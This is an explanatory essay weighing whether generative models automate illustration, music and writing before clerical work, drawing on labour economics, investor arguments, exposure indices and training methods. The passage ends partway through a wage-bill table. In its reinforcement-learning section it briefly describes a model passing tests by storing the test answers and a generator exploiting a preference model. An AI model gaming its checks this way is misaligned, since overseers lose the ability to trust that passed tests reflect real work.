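# Generative Models and Creative Work: Is Creative Production Automated Before Routine Cognitive Work?

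## The old forecast that creative work would be automated last

Generative models produce new text, images, sound or video from an instruction, after training on large collections of existing works. Most people first encountered them in 2022, when OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 and, later that year, the chatbot ChatGPT. For about two decades, many economists and engineers had forecast that computers would take over factory and clerical work early, and imaginative work last, if ever. Generative models undermined that forecast, and some technologists and investors now expect machines to take over illustration, songwriting and copywriting before bookkeeping or programming.

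Creative production means making images, music, prose, video or designs whose success depends on whether people like or use them. Routine cognitive work means office work, such as data entry, bookkeeping or answering standard customer queries, that follows rules somebody could write down. Programming fits neither description well. A programmer solves new problems, as a designer does, but the program has to run and give right answers, which doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Automation means a machine doing a task that a person used to do for pay.

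### Why bookkeeping came before art

Much of the forecast's logic comes from *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003), which looked at tasks to explain why computers seemed to raise the demand for educated workers. *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) later defined a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a capability the worker brings to it. Computers replace people in tasks, so the question for any task is whether a computer can do it.

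Autor and colleagues classed a task as "routine" if a machine could accomplish it by following explicit programmed instructions. This technical sense differs from ordinary usage. Most adults find driving through city traffic dull, but it counted as nonroutine because nobody in 2003 could write down the rules for it. Autor and colleagues took the idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". One of Polanyi's examples was poetry, where the rules of rhyme and metre do not contain what a poem conveys to its reader.

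They classed record-keeping, calculation and repetitive customer service, such as a bank teller's, as routine cognitive tasks, and expected computers to replace people in much of this work. They classed medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling and managing as nonroutine, along with anything demanding creativity, though they hedged by writing that such tasks "do not (yet) lend themselves to computerization". On this reasoning, bookkeeping would be automated before art because its rules were already written down, regardless of how hard people find the work.

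The model fits in one line:

$$Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta}\, L_N^{\beta}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

Here $Q$ is output, $L_R$ is routine labour, $L_N$ is nonroutine labour and $C$ is computer capital. Routine labour and computer capital are added together, so an employer will pay a routine worker no more than $\rho$, the price of the computing that does the same amount of work. Nonroutine labour multiplies everything in the bracket, so an hour of it becomes more valuable as routine input gets cheaper and more plentiful. With equal weights ($\beta = 1/2$), the nonroutine wage is $1/(4\rho)$. If the price of computing halves, the routine wage halves and the nonroutine wage doubles. An illustrator who belongs in $L_N$ therefore earns more whenever the price of computing falls.

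To test this, Autor and colleagues joined job descriptions from the US government's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* to census and survey data for 1960 to 1998. They scored the average job by where its task content would have ranked in 1960, so every measure starts at 50. Routine cognitive content rose slightly in the 1960s, then fell to 44 by 1998. Nonroutine analytic content rose to 59, and nonroutine interactive content, which covers dealing with and directing people, rose to 62.

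The timing is the better evidence. In the 1990s routine cognitive content fell within industries at a rate of about 3.6 points a decade, and the average growth in computer use, multiplied by the paper's regression coefficient, accounts for about 3.4 of those points. The same regression on the 1960s, before computers had spread through offices, shows no reliable relation. This is good support for the forecast about clerks, but the forecast about artists had much weaker support, since it rested on a limit of programming technique, and a footnote in the same paper mentions neural networks, software that learns patterns from examples, as a technology under development that had so far mattered little.

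### Creative intelligence as a bottleneck

Ten years later, computers had started to pass that limit. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, pointed out that driving in traffic and reading handwriting, two stock examples of what computers could not do, had become workable engineering problems. Programmers no longer needed to state the rules if they had enough data for a machine to find the patterns. So Frey, an economist, and Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, both at Oxford, kept the equation above but let computers replace all labour except three kinds, which they called engineering bottlenecks: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence.

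They put creativity on the list using the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's definition of it as producing ideas or artefacts that are novel and valuable. They thought novelty was easy. A program named AARON had been producing line drawings that galleries exhibited, and David Cope's EMI software composed in the style of particular composers. They thought value was harder because somebody would have to state our creative values clearly enough to encode them in a program, and those values change over time and differ between cultures. They judged that highly creative occupations were unlikely to be automated in the next decades unless someone found a way round this problem.

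People often quote Frey and Osborne's results without the method behind them. Working with a group of machine-learning researchers, Frey and Osborne marked 70 occupations by hand, giving each a 1 if computers could do all of its tasks given enough data and a 0 if not. Data entry keyers and file clerks got a 1, and fashion designers got a 0. They then described all 702 occupations in their sample by nine scores from O\*NET, a US government database of job characteristics. Two of these scores, "originality" and "fine arts", represented creative intelligence. They trained a statistical classifier on the 70 marked occupations to predict the marks from the scores, then used it to assign every occupation a probability of computerisation.

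| Occupation | Probability of computerisation |
|---|---|
| Music directors and composers | 0.015 |
| Photographers | 0.021 |
| Writers and authors | 0.038 |
| Fine artists, including illustrators | 0.042 |
| Software developers, applications | 0.042 |
| Graphic designers | 0.082 |
| Computer programmers | 0.48 |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 |
| Technical writers | 0.89 |
| Billing and posting clerks | 0.96 |
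| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 0.98 |
| Data entry keyers | 0.99 |

This estimate put 47 percent of US employment in the high-risk group, where the probability of automation was above 0.7. Frey and Osborne suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline with two waves. Transport, production and most office support jobs would be automated in the first, "perhaps a decade or two" away. The second would come only after engineers had overcome the creative and social bottlenecks.

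Frey and Osborne did not label illustrators by hand. Their classifier gave illustrators a low score because they rate high on the attributes the researchers had already chosen as obstacles to automation, so the score is not an independent finding. When they trained the classifier on half of the hand-labelled occupations and tested it on the rest, it ranked an automatable occupation above a non-automatable one about 89 percent of the time. This shows that their judgements were consistent, but doesn't establish whether they were right. Oddly, application developers tie with illustrators at 0.042, although Frey and Osborne suggest in the same paper that much of software engineering may soon be computerisable.

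Frey and Osborne asked only what machines could technically do, a limit that later retellings dropped. They made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", which would depend on wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance, and they modelled none of these. The Conversation's *Machines on the march threaten almost half of modern jobs* (2013) nevertheless told readers who wanted to keep their jobs to hone their creative and social skills, and said machines would not outpace people there for quite a while.

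### Altman's reversal

Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, once held the standard view. Jones (2023) recounts in *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI* that, at a conference in 2014, Altman predicted a computer doctor would beat people at crunching numbers, but said no system was anywhere near good at cases that needed judgment, creativity or empathy.

On 6 April 2022, Altman published *DALL•E 2*, a short post on a personal blog. Altman recalled that the conventional wisdom a decade earlier was that AI would affect physical labour first, then cognitive labour, and perhaps someday creative work, but wrote that "it now looks like it's going to go in the opposite order." The same day, Kahn (2022) reported in *Move over, Photoshop* that typing "a corgi on a beach" now produced a photorealistic picture of one.

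The post gives one concrete reason. Copilot, a programming assistant built on OpenAI's technology, made coders more productive but was still very far from writing a full program. DALL-E 2 would also help artists, but it could make what Altman called a "complete work" as well. An assistant leaves a person in the job, but a tool that produces finished work may not, and Altman added that AI would increasingly make some jobs "not very relevant". This is very weak evidence about employment, because it only compares two products on the day one of them launched. The post also simplifies the earlier forecast. Neither of the academic studies predicted that physical work as a whole would be automated first. Autor and colleagues saw little scope for computers to help or replace janitors and truck drivers, and Frey and Osborne put office clerks in the same first wave as factory workers.

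The comparison no longer holds. In October 2023, Jones reported, Altman still maintained that "creativity has been easier for AI than people thought". By September 2026, the examples of what AI could produce included complete programs as well as complete pictures. In Axios' *Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"* (2026), Altman describes software for one tiny corner of an industry, which would once have cost millions of dollars in engineers' pay, and a full computer game made for an audience of a few thousand.

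On jobs, Altman has moved the other way. In March 2026 Fortune (2026) reported a complaint that almost every company making layoffs blames AI, "whether or not it really is about AI". Two months later, Altman told a banking conference that he had expected far more white-collar jobs to have vanished by then and was "delighted to be wrong", according to *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (Small, 2026). *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a summary of an August interview published by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that he had expected a rapid shake-up of the software industry after the language model GPT-4 came out in 2023, but had underestimated the inertia of companies and people. Altman himself has the coding agent Codex and still copies and pastes between emails by hand. These are the impressions of a man whose company sells the tools, without employment data behind them.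 But he is also the person who announced the reversal, and in these remarks he distinguishes what the machines can do from what happens to paid work.

### From an instruction to a finished work

DALL-E 2 and many of its successors make pictures by removing noise. Engineers train them on a very large number of captioned images, mostly from the web. They mix random noise $\varepsilon$ into an image $x_0$ to get a noisy version, $x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$, where $a_t$ runs from nearly 1 (almost clean) to nearly 0 (pure static). A neural network estimates the noise from the noisy image, the noise level and the caption, and each error adjusts the network slightly. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure static, has the network estimate the noise, subtracts a portion of it, and repeats this tens or hundreds of times, using the user's instruction as the caption.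 Many systems make each estimate both with and without the instruction and exaggerate the difference, which makes the picture match the instruction more closely. Because the network has learned separately what goes with "monkey", "hat" and "paying taxes", it can combine them in a scene no one has photographed. Stratechery's *DALL-E, the Metaverse, and Zero Marginal Content* quotes this example from OpenAI's own explanation.

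A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word, by assigning a probability to every possible token given all the ones before it. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and predicts again. The user's instruction is the beginning of the text. The model is trained on books, articles and websites that would take a thousand human lifetimes to read, Frey and Osborne estimate in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, their 2023 reappraisal of the earlier forecast. A second round of training uses people's ratings of answers to make the preferred kind more likely. Frey and Osborne give the example of a user who asked ChatGPT for a scene from the sitcom *Seinfeld* in which Jerry has to learn a sorting algorithm. The request raised the probability of words typical of sitcom scripts, and the model produced a scene set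 in the usual café, with a joke at the end. Copilot generated computer code, which is also text, in the same way.

Music generators borrow from both methods, but the length of audio data makes music especially difficult. A CD-quality recording holds 44,100 measurements a second, so a three-minute song has almost eight million per channel, far too many to predict one at a time. A separate network therefore first learns to compress sound into a much shorter code and to turn the code back into sound. Some generators then predict that code piece by piece, as a language model predicts words, while others start from noise and clean it up, as an image generator does. They learn from recordings paired with descriptions of genre, mood and instruments, and, for songs, with lyrics. The user types a description, and sometimes lyrics, and gets finished audio with voice and accompaniment already mixed.

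None of these systems contains a statement of creative values, which Frey and Osborne thought someone would have to write. Taste enters indirectly, through the choices of the people who made the training works and, in many systems, through ratings of the output. The obstacle identified in 2013 was real for programs that run on stated rules, but generative models avoid it. Predicting a likely next word is usually good enough for a lyric, but the same mechanism is less suited to bookkeeping, where a likely digit in an invoice total may be wrong.

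### Three meanings of "automated first"

People who argue about the order of automation often mean different things by "first". One kind of work is first in capability if machines meet paying customers' standards there before they do elsewhere. It is first in cost advantage if machines become cheaper than people sooner, or by a larger factor. It is first in displacement if machines reduce the amount of paid human work in it earlier. In his 2022 post, Altman reasons from capability to a guess about displacement. The investors' argument is mostly about cost.

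OpenAI's video generator Sora shows that a company able to automate creative work may still choose to use its computing power elsewhere. The app went viral after its launch in September 2025, but six months later OpenAI announced its closure. Sora was using significant computing power when every leading AI company was short of it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reported that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on coding and other high-productivity uses. CEO Sam Altman also described the closure as a decision about where to put computing power, in an interview covered by Business Today's *"I felt terrible…," said OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on killing Sora* (2026). One firm's choice of products cannot settle what video costs to generate,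 but OpenAI judged that the same chips would earn more if used for coding.

A stock illustration and an invoice entry show the distinction on a small scale. A stock illustration is a ready-made picture that an artist places in a catalogue for many customers to license. An invoice entry is the supplier, date, amount and account that a clerk copies from a bill into the accounts.

Software could enter invoices long before it could illustrate, at least when the invoices arrived as electronic records in a fixed format. Businesses have had rule-based software that can post such invoices for decades. Software could not produce a decent illustration from a typed sentence until about 2022.

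Some invented prices illustrate the difference in cost. Without a model, an illustrator spends four hours on a picture at \$40 an hour, and a clerk spends three minutes on an invoice at \$20 an hour. With a model, each generated image costs 4 cents and the user makes ten to get a usable one, while reading an invoice costs 1 cent. A designer, paid the same rate as the illustrator, still spends five minutes choosing a picture, and the clerk still spends one minute checking the figures.

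| | Stock illustration | Invoice entry |
|---|---|---|
| Human cost | \$160 | \$1.00 |
| Cost of computation | \$0.40 | \$0.01 |
| Human cost ÷ computation | 400 | 100 |
| Human cost ÷ (computation + human checking) | 43 | 2.9 |

On these figures illustration is far ahead, and checking widens the gap because one minute is a large part of a three-minute job. But \$160 is the cost of drawing the picture, and no single customer pays it. If a licence costs \$10 and the designer also spends five minutes choosing from the catalogue, the customer compares \$13.33 with \$3.73. That is a factor of only 3.6, barely higher than the factor for the invoice. The cost advantage therefore depends heavily on whether one counts the artist's hours or the buyer's bill, and a quoted ratio means little unless the reader knows which was used.

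Displacement also depends on how many pieces people want. In the invented example, human time per invoice falls from three minutes to one. Faster entry doesn't increase the number of invoices, so clerks' hours on the task fall by two thirds once firms adopt the software, which may take years if Altman is right about inertia. Human time per picture falls from four hours to five minutes, a factor of 48, and the designer spends those five minutes. A customer can switch with the next picture, without replacing an accounting system or dismissing an employee, so illustrators may lose work sooner. But a small shop that never licensed a picture may now put one on every page of its website, and those pictures take no work from anyone.

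## The case that creative work is automated first

Investors at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Californian venture capital firm, made a full argument for the reversed order, which Altman had covered only in a short blog post. Seven months after his post, Appenzeller, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) predicted in *Art Isn’t Dead, It’s Just Machine-Generated* that models would replace artists "long before they'll replace programmers". In August 2023, Martin Casado, one of the group, and his colleague Sarah Wang explained in *The Economic Case for Generative AI and Foundation Models* why they expected generative models to make money where earlier AI start-ups had struggled.

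Casado and Wang work for a firm that invests in generative AI companies. In *The Economic Case for Generative AI (presentation)* (2023), a talk from that September, Casado describes how founders come to the firm with a plan to automate something, the firm invests, and he joins the board. Casado and Wang end their essay by urging anyone who has wanted to start a company to do it now. Their financial interest doesn't refute their argument, but it is a good reason to check the numbers.

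The 2022 essay compares Copilot with the image generator Stable Diffusion, though its authors suspected that the result would hold for text and music too. The essay does not cover clerical work, but Casado and Wang name two routine office tasks, reading cheques and answering customers' questions, as jobs where mistakes by AI are unacceptable.

### Mistakes that nobody has to fix

A program has to work, so somebody has to check what the model wrote, and Appenzeller and colleagues thought that checking took nearly as much effort as writing. They cited a study in which 40 percent of AI-generated code had security holes, in situations where such holes are especially dangerous. In other studies, Copilot raised productivity by a factor of two at most, about as much as earlier programming tools had. Pictures and stories have no comparable test of whether they work, and Casado and Wang count them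 as correct if they appeal to the user. Casado joked in the talk that even the right number of fingers may be optional in science fiction, and a16z called the ability to make things up "a feature rather than a bug" for some uses.

Some algebra shows how much depends on checking. Suppose each attempt costs $c$ to generate and $v$ to check, and a fraction $p$ of attempts is good enough. If the user throws away the bad ones and tries again, an acceptable result costs on average

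$$\frac{c+v}{p}.$$

People can reject a bad picture at a glance, so $v$ is tiny and a low $p$ does little harm. But if checking a program costs 80 percent as much as writing it, and half the attempts are good, an accepted program costs at least 1.6 times as much as one written by hand. Invoices fall in between. In the earlier invented example, the clerk needed three minutes to enter an invoice and one to check it, so the software saves money if at least slightly more than a third of its entries are right. The argument was strong against programming tools in 2022 but is much weaker against bookkeeping software.

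The formula leaves out mistakes that go undetected, which were Casado and Wang's concern about cheques. They imagine a cherry-picking robot that costs \$20 million to build at 80 percent accuracy, \$200 million at 90 percent and perhaps \$1 billion at 95 percent. These invented figures illustrate why start-ups hired people to handle the rare cases, and why their costs then grew with their sales.

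If creative work is automated before clerical work because its mistakes do less harm, creative jobs should rank higher relative to clerical ones on an index that penalizes harmful mistakes. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (Gao and Huang, 2026) builds such an index. Four language models rated 2,087 work activities from 0 to 3 for whether AI could do the activity alone, and from 1 to 5 for the harm a failure would cause. An activity gets the full score of 1 only if it has the top capability rating and a harm rating of 1 or 2. A serious risk of lawsuits caps the score at 0.3, and a risk of injury or death reduces it to zero. A task that combines several activities gets the lowest of their scores.

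| Occupation | Score |
|---|---|
| Editors | 0.70 |
| Word processors and typists | 0.68 |
| Fashion designers | 0.67 |
| Video game designers | 0.66 |
| Data entry keyers | 0.65 |
| Poets, lyricists and creative writers | 0.64 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 0.64 |

All seven score among the fifteen highest of 923 occupations, with the creative ones mixed in with the clerical ones. The scores are language-model estimates, and Gao and Huang chose the caps themselves, although the ranking hardly changed under stricter and looser ones. They explain the high scores by noting that mistakes in such jobs usually cause correctable inefficiencies. Tolerance for error seems to distinguish desk work from surgery much better than it distinguishes creative work from clerical work.

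Some commercial art can also be wrong. Appenzeller and colleagues expected models to replace product photography, but a picture of a shoe has to show the shoe the shop sells. By 2023, programming no longer fitted the argument well. Casado and Wang noted that programmers work with a model in small steps and correct it as they go, so customers check the output themselves and the start-up doesn't have to pay for it.

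### A whole picture for a tenth of a cent

Like Altman, Appenzeller and colleagues emphasize that image generators produce finished work. Even for a basic program, the user had to review, edit and test many of Copilot's snippets, but the user of an image generator could type a request and pick from a dozen finished pictures in under a minute. Appenzeller retrained a model on a few dozen personal photographs for about 50 cents, and could then generate portraits in Paris or as Captain America. The team trained another model on 70 drawings by Yoko Li, a co-author and the firm's cartoonist, and invited readers to guess which of a set of drawings were Li's own. The exercise is a good demonstration of mimicry, though nobody counted the readers' guesses. Li also found that the model suggested more ways to draw a subject than Li had thought of alone.

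Both essays then work out what a picture costs.

| | 2022 essay | 2023 essay |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per image | \$0.001 | \$0.001 |
| Assumed human price | \$10 | \$100 |
| Assumed human time | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Time to generate | a few seconds | 1 second |
| Claimed cost advantage | 10,000 times | 100,000 times |
| Claimed speed advantage | about 10 times | 3,600 times |

The cost advantage grew tenfold between the essays only because the assumed price of human work rose tenfold. In both, the authors call that price an underestimate and say that real commissions cost hundreds of dollars or more. The speed figures differ because the 2023 figure counts only the one second of computation, while the cautious 2022 figure also allows time for someone to choose a picture. Neither cost figure includes that person's pay.

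Even if the ratios were right, they wouldn't show that art is automated first. Casado and Wang also compare a lawyer, who costs hundreds of dollars an hour, with a model that answers questions about a legal brief for a fraction of a cent. They expected the economic effect to be larger in industries with higher median wages. By that rule, lawyers would be automated before most illustrators. Data entry keyers would be automated late because their wages are low. This supports part of the claim, but for a reason that has nothing to do with creativity.

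The authors claimed less than their headline figures suggest. Appenzeller and colleagues said that image generators, like programming assistants, need some user supervision, and that artists would adopt them as tools. They argued that people couldn't compete with the volume of work computers produce, not that computers were better "on a 1:1 basis". Casado and Wang called their own numbers unscientific and saw little indication that models could or would replace all work of this kind.

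### Recombining earlier work

Appenzeller and colleagues argued that a model trained on existing pictures may be able to cover "the practical range of creative outputs" by combining and recombining earlier art. The music and film industries have long sold knock-offs of popular albums and films, and a customer who wants a cheerful picture for a newsletter doesn't need a new style of painting. Appenzeller and colleagues considered software different because much of a system's value lies in a long tail of details and workarounds, and earlier systems don't contain all the parts that future ones will need.

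This is plausible for art, though they offer no estimate of how much commercial demand recombination could meet. The contrast with software is less fair, because it compares ordinary art with difficult engineering. It would be better to compare a stock illustration with a routine business program, most of which somebody has written before, and an original feature film with a new operating system. They also quote the programmer Jeremy Howard's complaint that OpenAI's coding model wrote verbose code because it was "generating average code". Average code may be good enough for a small firm's booking page, just as an average picture is good enough for its newsletter. Entering an invoice requires no originality, so the premise gives no reason to expect art to be automated before bookkeeping.

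### Evolution and Moravec's paradox

Casado and Wang's most ambitious argument is that machines should compete with people much better at language and creative work than at seeing and moving, because the human brain has had far less time to evolve for that work. Over hundreds of millions of years, they wrote, evolution has trained the brain to find berries and avoid lions, which makes it hard to beat at seeing and moving. It also needs little power. A self-driving car's computers may draw over 1,300 watts for a job that the brain does on about 12. Language and creative work are at most 100,000 years old by their estimate, and Casado put the figure at 50,000 in his talk.

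The idea comes from Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation in the 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests but had great trouble matching a one-year-old at perception and movement. Moravec argued that people find seeing and walking easy because evolution has perfected them, while abstract thought is recent and only seems hard because we're bad at it.

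*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives a more careful version of this argument. Recording the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take about 100 terabytes, but the human genome holds only about 400 megabytes, so evolution can't have written skills directly into the brain. It can only have improved the brain's design and way of learning, and it will have done so most for skills that are both very old and very important for reproduction. Erdil suggests a rough test based on how much people differ in a skill. They hardly differ in skills that evolution has perfected, so a large gap between the average person and the best, after equal training, is a sign that machines will catch up early.

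Erdil expects novels, music and digital art to be automated early, along with software engineering, the abstract parts of scientific research and much of senior management. On this account, the work of artists and programmers is automated at about the same time. Casado and Wang's examples of recently evolved skills also include the work of programmers and lawyers.

The premise that newer skills are easier to automate gives even less reason to expect art to be automated before clerical work. People were painting caves tens of thousands of years ago, while writing, which bookkeeping requires, is only five or six thousand years old, so the premise implies that bookkeeping should be automated first. Erdil's test could still support the claim that art comes first, since illustrators probably differ more in ability than data entry keyers do. But people can perform alike either because evolution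 has perfected a skill, as with walking, or because the task is simple, as with copying a number from one form to another. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Erdil presents it as one signal among many.

Arvind Narayanan, a faculty associate at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, disputes Moravec's paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Narayanan writes that nobody has tested the paradox, and that it looks true because AI researchers concentrate on tasks that are hard for people and easy for machines, or the reverse. They take little interest in tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as identifying hit songs. Much routine office work is easy for both. For example, a rule-based program can post an electronic invoice, and so can a new clerk. The paradox doesn't cover such work, so it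 is a poor guide to whether art will be automated before or after it.

### An index built on the paradox

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, turned Erdil's account into scores for US occupations. Exposure, in such indices, means the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, or a score that stands for it. Schaal had three language models mark more than 19,000 task descriptions 0, 1 or 2 on each of four factors:

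- how much trained professionals differ in their performance, which stands in for Moravec's paradox
- how much digital training data exists
- how little unspoken know-how the task needs
- how little it depends on abilities where the brain is still more efficient than software

The index is the average of the four. Graphic designers ranked third among all occupations, behind online merchants and logistics analysts. Among ten broad job categories, management, STEM and the sciences scored highest, while maintenance, agriculture and construction scored lowest. Schaal's paper names only those six categories, which do not include office work.

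A regression in the paper gives indirect evidence about clerks. With several other exposure measures held constant, an occupation with one standard deviation more routine cognitive content scores 0.047 points higher on the index, which runs from 0 to 2. On differences in performance alone, the factor that represents Moravec's paradox, it scores 0.072 points lower. So clerical work scores slightly higher than other work on the index as a whole, but lower on that factor. Both effects are small, and the overall figure doesn't match the rest of the table. With equal weights it should be the average of the four factors' figures, about 0.018, so I would not rely on it much.

 

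Schaal's instructions also biased the models against rating art as easy to automate. Schaal told them to treat creative synthesis as a human advantage, and gave copying data from paper forms as an example of a task that needs hardly any know-how. Graphic designers still came third, which is some support for expecting digital art to be automated early, though it doesn't show that art will be automated before data entry.

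Indices that aren't based on evolutionary theory also rank some creative occupations as highly exposed. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a study of job postings, places poets, lyricists and creative writers among the most exposed occupations. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) places media professionals near the top of a British ranking, but the group that includes clerical workers averages the 65th percentile in that ranking, just below senior managers and professionals at the 69th. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, compared seven exposure models and found that they disagree considerably, so small differences in rank between a poet and a typist mean little.

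### Why the investors expected more jobs

The people who predicted that models would replace artists also predicted more work. Casado and Wang expected more jobs because of the Jevons paradox. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that using coal more efficiently would increase the total amount burned. Similarly, if pictures become much cheaper, people may want so many more of them that total spending rises. Appenzeller and colleagues declined to predict exactly how the creative industries would change, but thought the new artists would be "systems builders", meaning people who make software.

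More pictures need not mean more work for illustrators. In the earlier invented example, human time per picture fell by a factor of 48, so customers would have to want 48 times as many pictures just to keep total hours the same, and designers would work those hours. Steele and Cruz add a second condition. Demand for an occupation grows when customers respond strongly to lower prices and when technology cannot easily take the worker's place. They use a standard production function, which with equal weights is

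$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}A^{r} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{r}\right]^{1/r}$$

where $Y$ is output, $A$ is technology, $H$ is human work, and a higher $r$ means that one replaces the other more easily. A firm starts with 10 units of each and produces 10 reports. Then its technology becomes twice as effective. If customers still want only 10 reports, the firm needs 6.7 units of human work when the two are hard to exchange ($r = -1$), but only 1.8 when they are easy to exchange ($r = 0.8$). Steele and Cruz's examples of easy exchange include chatbots that write a website's marketing copy in place of copywriters.

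## The case that routine and checkable work is automated first

Some people expect checkable work to be automated first because, if a computer can do the checking, a model can practise a task millions of times without human supervision. It should therefore improve fastest at work that has right answers. Frey and Osborne (2023), in *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI*, made the general point that AI does well when it has clear data and a clear goal, such as maximising the score in a video game. Appenzeller and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the need for checking. They expected programmers to outlast artists because a program has to work and somebody has to check it.

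Work has a correctness constraint when its output must pass some test of being right, not just be pleasing. Autor and colleagues argued that older office software could do a task only if a programmer wrote down the rules for doing it. A model that learns by practice needs only a test for good results, which is often much easier to write. For example, most people couldn't list the steps for writing a tax program, but with a set of past returns they could say what it should calculate.

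### Learning from a test

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it try things and rewarding what works. For programming, engineers collect problems that come with tests. One problem might ask for a function that calculates the sales tax on an invoice, and its tests would check the function against invoices whose tax is already known.

The model writes several attempts at the same problem, say eight. They differ because it picks each token partly by chance. A computer runs each attempt against the tests and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes them all and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose two of the eight pass. The average reward is 0.25, so the two successes score 0.75 above average and the six failures 0.25 below. The training program then changes the network to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely:

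$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{i=1}^{8} (r_i - \bar r)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, $x$ is the problem, $y_i$ is attempt $i$, $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward. The model gives that attempt probability $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction to move $\theta$ to raise that probability. The process then repeats with other problems.

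The model can learn without being shown a correct program, but it has to succeed occasionally. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. Extra computation helps by allowing more attempts. A model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time has a 34 percent chance of at least one success in eight attempts and a 96 percent chance in 64. As the model improves, engineers can give it harder problems.

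This training avoids a data shortage that Frey and Osborne expected to last. They thought more training data would be hard to find because language models had already been trained on a considerable part of the internet, and that creative and social work was unlikely to be widely automated soon without a major breakthrough. A model trained against tests generates its own training data, but only for work that has tests.

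Tests also help after training, because a coding agent can run them, read the error message and correct its program before a person sees it. In the earlier formula for the cost of an acceptable result, $(c+v)/p$, automatic tests reduce the cost of checking, $v$, and practice raises the share of good attempts, $p$. Appenzeller and colleagues assumed a person would do the checking.

The argument has limits even for software. Tests cover only what their author thought of, and a model can learn to pass them without solving the problem, for example by storing the right answers for the test invoices. A program can also pass every test and still be insecure or not what the customer wanted.

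Bookkeeping is partly checkable too. A computer can confirm that debits equal credits and that the ledger agrees with the bank statement, but a restaurant bill recorded as a travel expense passes both checks. In customer service, a computer can confirm that a refund followed the company's policy, but not that the customer was satisfied. So this argument gives a strong reason to expect rapid progress in programming and a weaker one for clerical work, where simple rules have already automated many of the easiest tasks.

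### A reward for taste

A computer can check that a poster is the right size and gives the right date, but it has no comparable test of whether anyone will stop to look at the poster. A songwriter could judge a song by its sales, but those come weeks later and depend on promotion and who sings it. Frey and Osborne asked of genuinely new work, "for what should you optimise?", and thought much of human creativity lay in answering this.

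Engineers can get round part of this problem by learning the reward from people. They show raters two posters, ask which is better, and repeat this many thousands of times. A second network, called a preference model, learns to give each poster a score $s$ so that the scores predict the raters' choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

The preference model scores posters so that two with equal scores should each win half the time, and one with a one-point lead should win 73 percent of the time. It can score new posters without a rater, and reinforcement learning can use that score in place of a test result. The same method works for text and music. Creative work therefore offers some training signal.

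The signal is worse, however, because the preference model only estimates what raters like, and a generator trained against it for long enough will produce pictures that the model scores too highly. If the raters preferred bright colours, the score may keep rising as the colours become garish. Engineers can fix a bad software test by writing a better one, but to fix a preference model they have to collect new ratings from people.

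Training on preferences can also make the output bland. Engineers usually maximise a picture's score $s$ minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the original model. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each picture by $e^{s/\beta}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose the original model makes a quiet poster and a strange one equally often, and 60 percent of raters prefer the quiet one. The quiet poster's score is then higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model makes the quiet poster 60 percent of the time, matching the raters. With $\beta = 0.1$, it makes the quiet poster 98 percent of the time, even though 40 percent of raters prefer the strange one.

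Frey and Osborne drew a similar conclusion from the training data. A model that learns from large parts of the internet tends to write like the average page: "Average input yields average output." This is too pessimistic about quality, since training on ratings can lift a model well above the average page, though it can also reduce variety. Less variety matters little to a customer who wants an inoffensive picture for a newsletter, and a customer who wants a strange poster can ask for one. Blandness therefore protects artists with a distinctive style much better than it protects stock illustrators.

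### Where the wages are

The second argument for the opposing view is that a company selling automation has most to gain where employers spend most on wages, because it can charge for part of the wages it saves. The table shows each occupation's wage bill in the United States, calculated by multiplying employment by mean pay for May 2025. Both figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

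| Occupation | Employees | Mean pay | Wage bill (\$ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine artists, including illustrators | 11,220 | \$73,150 | 0.8 |
| Writers and authors | 47,940 | \$86,090 | 4.1 |
| Musicians and singers | 36,180 | \$60.46 an hour | under 4.6 |
| Data entry keyers | 127,080 | \$43,310 | 5.5 |
| Graphic designers | 197,830 | \$70,560 | 14 |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,373,680 | \$53,560 | 74 |
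| Customer service representatives | 2,595,750 | \$46,590 | 121 |
| Software developers | 1,687,890 | \$148,100 | 250 |

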